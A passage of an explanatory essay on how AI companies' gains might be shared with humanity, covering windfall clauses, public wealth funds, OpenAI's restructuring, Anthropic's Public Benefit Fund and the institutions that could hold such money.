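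At today's world output of about $120 trillion, the clause would take effect at annual profits of $120 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $130 billion in 2025, so it would have owed about $100 million, or roughly a cent for each person on Earth. To pay everyone $100 a year, a single company would need annual profits of about $5.2 trillion, far more than any company has earned. The clause therefore insures against one extreme outcome and would pay very little if AI companies only became as profitable as today's largest businesses.

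#### Why would a company sign?

Promising to give away money it will probably never earn costs a company little. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1 percent chance of reaching the profits in their example, and that it would then owe $488 billion a year forever. They put the expected cost in present value at $649 million. Discounting at their rate of 10 percent a year actually gives about $1 billion, which is still modest for a large company. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million that year alone.

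The low expected cost also helps make the promise legal. American courts judge a corporate donation by what the directors could expect when they approved it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but nobody could have known in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

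By the same reasoning, AI companies become harder to persuade to adopt the clause as they grow. A company that now puts its chance of such profits at 20 percent would face at least 20 times the expected cost, and its shareholders would have more reason to object.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) is more optimistic. It models a race in which companies feel pressure to release powerful AI before it is safe. In the model, companies gained from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of scenarios, joined more often when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to leave after learning how capable their rivals were. A likely reason is that a company has less to fear from losing a race if the winner has promised to share the gains. But the companies in the model are simplified, and real companies have had several years since the paper to adopt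 such a clause.

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, because elected governments would decide how to spend the money. They answer that a single company can agree to a clause without the political majority that a tax needs. A clause could also send money abroad, which most taxes do not. They worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying or break their word, and think that careful drafting would solve only part of the problem.

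They also left open who should distribute the money. The Windfall Trust, which began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, took up that question. It envisaged an international institution that could support people around the world if AI took their jobs. The Trust is now a separate nonprofit that works mainly on policy research. It does not appear to hold shares in any frontier AI company or to have begun paying anyone.

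### A public stake in the companies

Huang and Manning prefer "predistribution" to waiting for enormous profits. Predistribution means giving people skills, tools and shares in productive assets before the inequality appears. Among other things, they suggest a public wealth fund, which holds shares or other assets for the public and may pay out the returns. Their model is Norway, which taxes oil profits at 78 percent and saves much of the money in a national fund. AI companies could contribute shares in proportion to their use of publicly funded research.

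US senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the public a 50 percent stake in AI companies such as OpenAI, held in a public wealth fund. Hale (2026) takes the title *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* from the campaign for the plan. But if the companies took something from everyone whose writing they used, they also took it from writers in Kenya and Brazil. Restitution would have to include those writers, while an American fund would normally pay only Americans.

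Sam Altman asked to meet Sanders that same week. Cappelletti and Kim report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (2026) that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support a stake as large as 50 percent.

Altman had made a similar proposal in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay a tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in shares to a fund, which would distribute money and shares to every adult American. If a company paid by issuing new shares and the public never sold any, the public would own half the company after about 28 years. Altman's plan and Sanders's therefore differ more in how quickly the public would get its stake than in the final size of that stake, and a slow transfer gives early investors much longer to profit.

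Cappelletti and Kim count President Donald Trump among the politicians who want the public to have a stake in AI's growth. In August 2025, his administration had already taken about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in return for money, most of which the government had previously promised Intel as grants. The government owns those shares, and households receive no payments from them.

#### What the survey found

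In July 2026, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults, and 69 percent supported forcing AI companies to hand over half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Random error for a sample that size is only about two percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the majority.

Stanciuc acknowledges that the wording of the question could explain some of the result. People may support a fund that pays them a dividend but change their minds when they hear that their pension owns shares in the same companies. Stanciuc also connects the result to layoffs, since technology companies accounted for nearly a third of American job cuts in the first half of 2026. Support may fall if the job market improves.

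The survey is good evidence that public ownership is popular in the United States, but it doesn't show that Americans want to share the gains with the rest of the world, since a fund for Americans would exclude about 96 percent of humanity. Philosophers who put fellow citizens first might defend such a fund, but it would not meet the Central Claim.

### Sharing between countries

The main international proposal is António Guterres's Global Fund on AI. Its $3 billion target is less than 1 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2025. The fund would not send money to individuals, and contributions would be voluntary.

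Governments may also have selfish reasons to share. A country that leads in AI could offer others money, supervised access to its best models or a part in testing them. In return, those countries might accept common safety rules or give up a dangerous AI project. The Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, was partly a bargain of this kind, because it gave the United States stronger allies and new customers. O'Keefe has proposed a coalition of countries that would regulate AI at home and prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would share the benefits to compensate them for the burden.

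Such a bargain depends on how much the other side trusts the promise. Suppose a country would give up its own AI programme for $100 billion. If it is certain that the leading country will pay, a promise of $100 billion is enough. If it thinks the chance of payment is only 50 percent, it will want a promise of at least $200 billion, and at 10 percent, at least $1 trillion. The leader can make its promise more credible by paying in instalments or by depositing the money with a third party in advance.

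Promises become less credible as the leading country gets further ahead, because a country with overwhelming military and economic power could break its word without being punished. Other countries might then demand something the leader cannot take back, such as a copy of the model's weights. That would share power as well as benefits. Unlike a shipment of medicine, the weights of a frontier model might shift the balance of power between two countries, so the leader would have good reason to refuse.

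The strategic case is probably the most realistic argument for sharing between governments, because it doesn't require generosity. But it favours countries with something to trade. China could offer to slow down its AI development, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Malawi has no frontier AI programme to give up, so a purely strategic bargain could leave out the people with the strongest claims based on need.

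### What OpenAI has committed

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit. It abolished the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received a stake of about 26 percent in the company. That stake was then worth about $130 billion, or $16 for each person alive. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Its percentage shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares to other investors.

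A simplified example shows what changed. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion with a cap of 100 times, and the nonprofit received only what was left after they had taken their $1 trillion:

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

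In this example, the stake is worth more to the nonprofit until the company's value reaches about $1.35 trillion, and the cap is worth more after that. The real caps were more complicated, and the promise of extra shares would narrow the difference. Still, in the restructuring the nonprofit gained a more certain benefit but gave up much of what it would have received from an extraordinary success, the case the windfall clause was meant for.

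The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring, because they oversee charities in their states. They allowed it on conditions, including that the foundation keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and that the directors put the mission before shareholders' profits on questions of safety and security. Elon Musk's lawsuit failed without settling whether OpenAI had kept its original promise.

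Fortune (2026) offers the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning about such arrangements. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. After a dispute over sales in Israeli-occupied territory, Unilever sold the Israeli business against that board's wishes. It later fired the brand's chief executive and then spun off its ice cream businesses. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position because it can dismiss the company's directors, but nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's board would mostly be dismissing its own members.

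### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 percent of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its board may add another 2 percent "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

Those words have two possible meanings, and the difference is large. Suppose the company becomes ten times as valuable:

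- **If the steps compound**, each one requires a value 50 percent higher than the last. Five steps multiply the value by 7.6 and a sixth would multiply it by 11.4, so a tenfold rise completes five. The ceiling is 5 + (5 × 2) = 15 percent.
- **If every step is counted from the baseline**, each one requires an increase of half the original value. A tenfold rise is an increase of 900 percent, which contains 18 such steps. The ceiling is 5 + (18 × 2) = 41 percent.

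The announcement does not say whether the steps compound, but the registration document that Anthropic filed eight days later shows that they do. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the rule, under which the board may add shares "each time our share price appreciates 50% above the prior share price milestone". The first milestone is the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public.

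That price was $83, so the first five steps are at about $125, $187, $280, $420 and $630. The share price reaches a step only when it has closed above that level on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so a brief surge does not count. After a tenfold rise, the fund's actual share would be just under 14 percent, even if Anthropic issued no other shares, because each new batch also increases the total number of shares. The board does not have to add any shares.

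The filing also changed the status of the first 5 percent. According to Token Runner, Anthropic said in the filing that it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares, and did not mention a stockholder vote. These Class N shares have no vote on general matters.

Anthropic also says that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good, but only the 5 percent is new. The rest comes from the co-founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their own holdings and from a programme in which the company matches shares that employees promise to charity. These donations could do a great deal of good, but the donors don't have to spread them across humanity.

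Anthropic has not decided who will benefit from the fund either. It mentions large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", and gives workers affected by AI as an example of people it might help. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported three days after the announcement that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. Under the rules Token Runner quotes, Anthropic's board decides on payments until it approves another arrangement.

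### How much is that per person?

Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. The company completed its sale of shares to the public on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). At the offering price of $83 a share, it was valued at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower value of $1.3 trillion at a higher price of $97, presumably because it counts only shares that already exist.

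The price had fallen to $88.91 by the close on 20 November, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. On the broader count, that makes the company worth about $1.6 trillion. With 8.2 billion people in the world and 342 million in the United States, the sums are:

| | May 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of Anthropic** | $965 billion | About $1.6 trillion |
| **Value of the fund's shares** | $48 billion (5%) | $75 billion (846.8 million shares) |
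| **The fund, per person alive** | $6 | $9 |
| **Half of the company, per person alive** | $59 | $98 |
| **Half of the company, per US resident** | $1,400 | $2,300 |

These amounts could change quickly. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people had suggested a value of $2 trillion only weeks before the sale. A law that took half of the company might lower the share price, and the price would also fall if the public fund then sold all its shares at once.

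They are also one-off payments. A fund meant to last could spend perhaps 4 percent of its value each year. For Anthropic's fund that would be about $3 billion, as much as Guterres wants for his whole global fund, but only 37 cents per person worldwide. A fund holding half of the company would provide about $4 a year for everyone in the world, or $94 for each American if the money went only to Americans.

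Sanders's plan covers other companies too. If the companies were worth $5 trillion in total, a half share would come to about $300 each if divided among everyone alive, or $7,300 each if divided among Americans only. Paying out 4 percent a year would give each person $12 in the first case and $290 in the second. An extra $12 would matter to someone living on $3 a day, but it is only four days' income. At current values, even public ownership of half the industry would probably not give everyone the "something significant" that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have in mind.

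Payments could be larger if Anthropic grew. If its share price rose tenfold from $83 and the board added every possible share, the fund would hold about 2.7 billion shares worth $2.3 trillion, or about $275 for each person. Payments would also be larger if they went only to poor people. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and the fund's present shares would come to $94 for each of them.

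#### Getting the money to people

Very small payments can cost more to deliver than they are worth. The World Bank estimates that about 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile money account and roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. If it costs $2 to find a person, check that she has not already been paid and send the money, delivery uses up more than a fifth of a $9 payment and costs more than five times as much as an annual payment of 37 cents.

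A fund that small would do better to pay for projects that don't require a list of recipients, such as trials of an unpatented drug or bulk purchases of vaccines. Each project would still miss some people, so the fund would need many projects, and a record of whom they had missed, to satisfy the Central Claim. Giving everyone cash becomes practical only with much larger amounts.

### Who can act for humanity?

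A trustee holds property for other people's benefit. In an ordinary family trust, the beneficiaries know who they are and can sue a trustee who spends their money on himself. Humanity has no agent who can sue a company that breaks its promise, vote out the people who manage a fund or refuse a bad offer on its behalf.

No one can refuse an offer on humanity's behalf, and this affects how much is offered. An employer negotiating pay with a trade union knows that the workers might strike. Anthropic chose 5 percent and Sanders chose 50 without bargaining with anyone who represented the world's population. This is also a problem for companies, because one that wanted to settle its debt to humanity could find no one to agree on an amount or promise not to ask for more next year.

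Three kinds of institution could hold the money in humanity's place:

| | Who chooses the recipients? | Who can enforce the promise? | Who is most likely to be left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company-owned fund** | The company's board | The board itself and, to a limited extent, large stockholders | Anyone the board does not choose |
| **National fund** | The legislature | Voters, and courts if the law gives people a right to payment | Foreigners |
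| **International body** | Member governments | Member governments, mostly through diplomacy | People whose governments stay out or keep the money |

#### A company-owned fund

A company can set up a fund quickly and spend the money in any country. Anthropic cites flexibility as its reason for making the fund a wholly owned company instead of a charity. But that flexibility means Anthropic could also abandon its plans for the fund. According to the filing quoted by Token Runner, the fund's shares "may be transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold". Anthropic promised in its announcement that none of the shares would pay for lobbying or political donations, but did not repeat this promise in the filing.

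Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its purpose, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance the two, and in a listed company they may need to own as much as $2 million in shares. The directors owe no legal duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Anthropic acknowledges that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them directly accountable for doing so.

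Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust partly to address this weakness. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect four of its seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to elect the other three. Zinner reports that the existing trustees choose new ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust may well make the company behave better, but it gives a farmer in Malawi no way to complain if the fund ignores her.

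The OpenAI Foundation is somewhat more accountable because it is a charity. Its directors choose whom to help, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court if the directors misuse its assets. California's attorney general answers to the state's voters, and Delaware's answers to the state's government and voters.

#### A national fund

One advantage of a national fund is that its beneficiaries can vote, but they still may not be able to enforce a payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of its funding. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the dividend, because the legislature must approve the spending each year. Voters still had some power, and the dividend became a major issue in the next governor's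 election.

A country's legislature could decide to send a tenth of its AI fund's income abroad, but a later legislature could cancel the payments. The foreigners who lost them could not vote against it and, in most cases, would have no right to sue. A national fund is therefore the most dependable choice for the country's own citizens but one of the least dependable for everyone else.

#### An international body

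An international body could include every country in its rules, but it would still deal mainly with governments, since only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. If a government kept its people's share, those people would usually have to rely on domestic courts, which tend to be weakest in the countries where governments are most likely to do this. An international body also has no power over countries that refuse to join, just as the International Seabed Authority has none over the United States.

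Paying individuals directly would reduce this risk. The body could publish how much each person should receive, so people would at least know if someone had taken their money. But the body would need each government's permission to operate in its territory, and a dictator could refuse.

#### Making a promise harder to break

None of these institutions solves the problem alone, but a company could combine some of their strengths by giving its shares irrevocably to an independent trust with a fixed formula for dividing the income. The formula would leave trustees less freedom to favour their friends, and outsiders could check whether the trustees had followed it.

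The company could also sign contracts that give existing organisations, such as UNICEF or the vaccine alliance Gavi, legal rights to stated shares of the income. These organisations would not represent humanity, and nobody elected them to do so, but they would have a strong interest in collecting the money and could sue the company if it stopped paying.

The disadvantage is that the money would be hard to redirect if circumstances changed. A trust set up today to retrain translators might be useless in 20 years. Its deed could allow changes with the consent of the trustees and a court. This would preserve some of the flexibility Anthropic wants but take the decision away from the company that made the promise.
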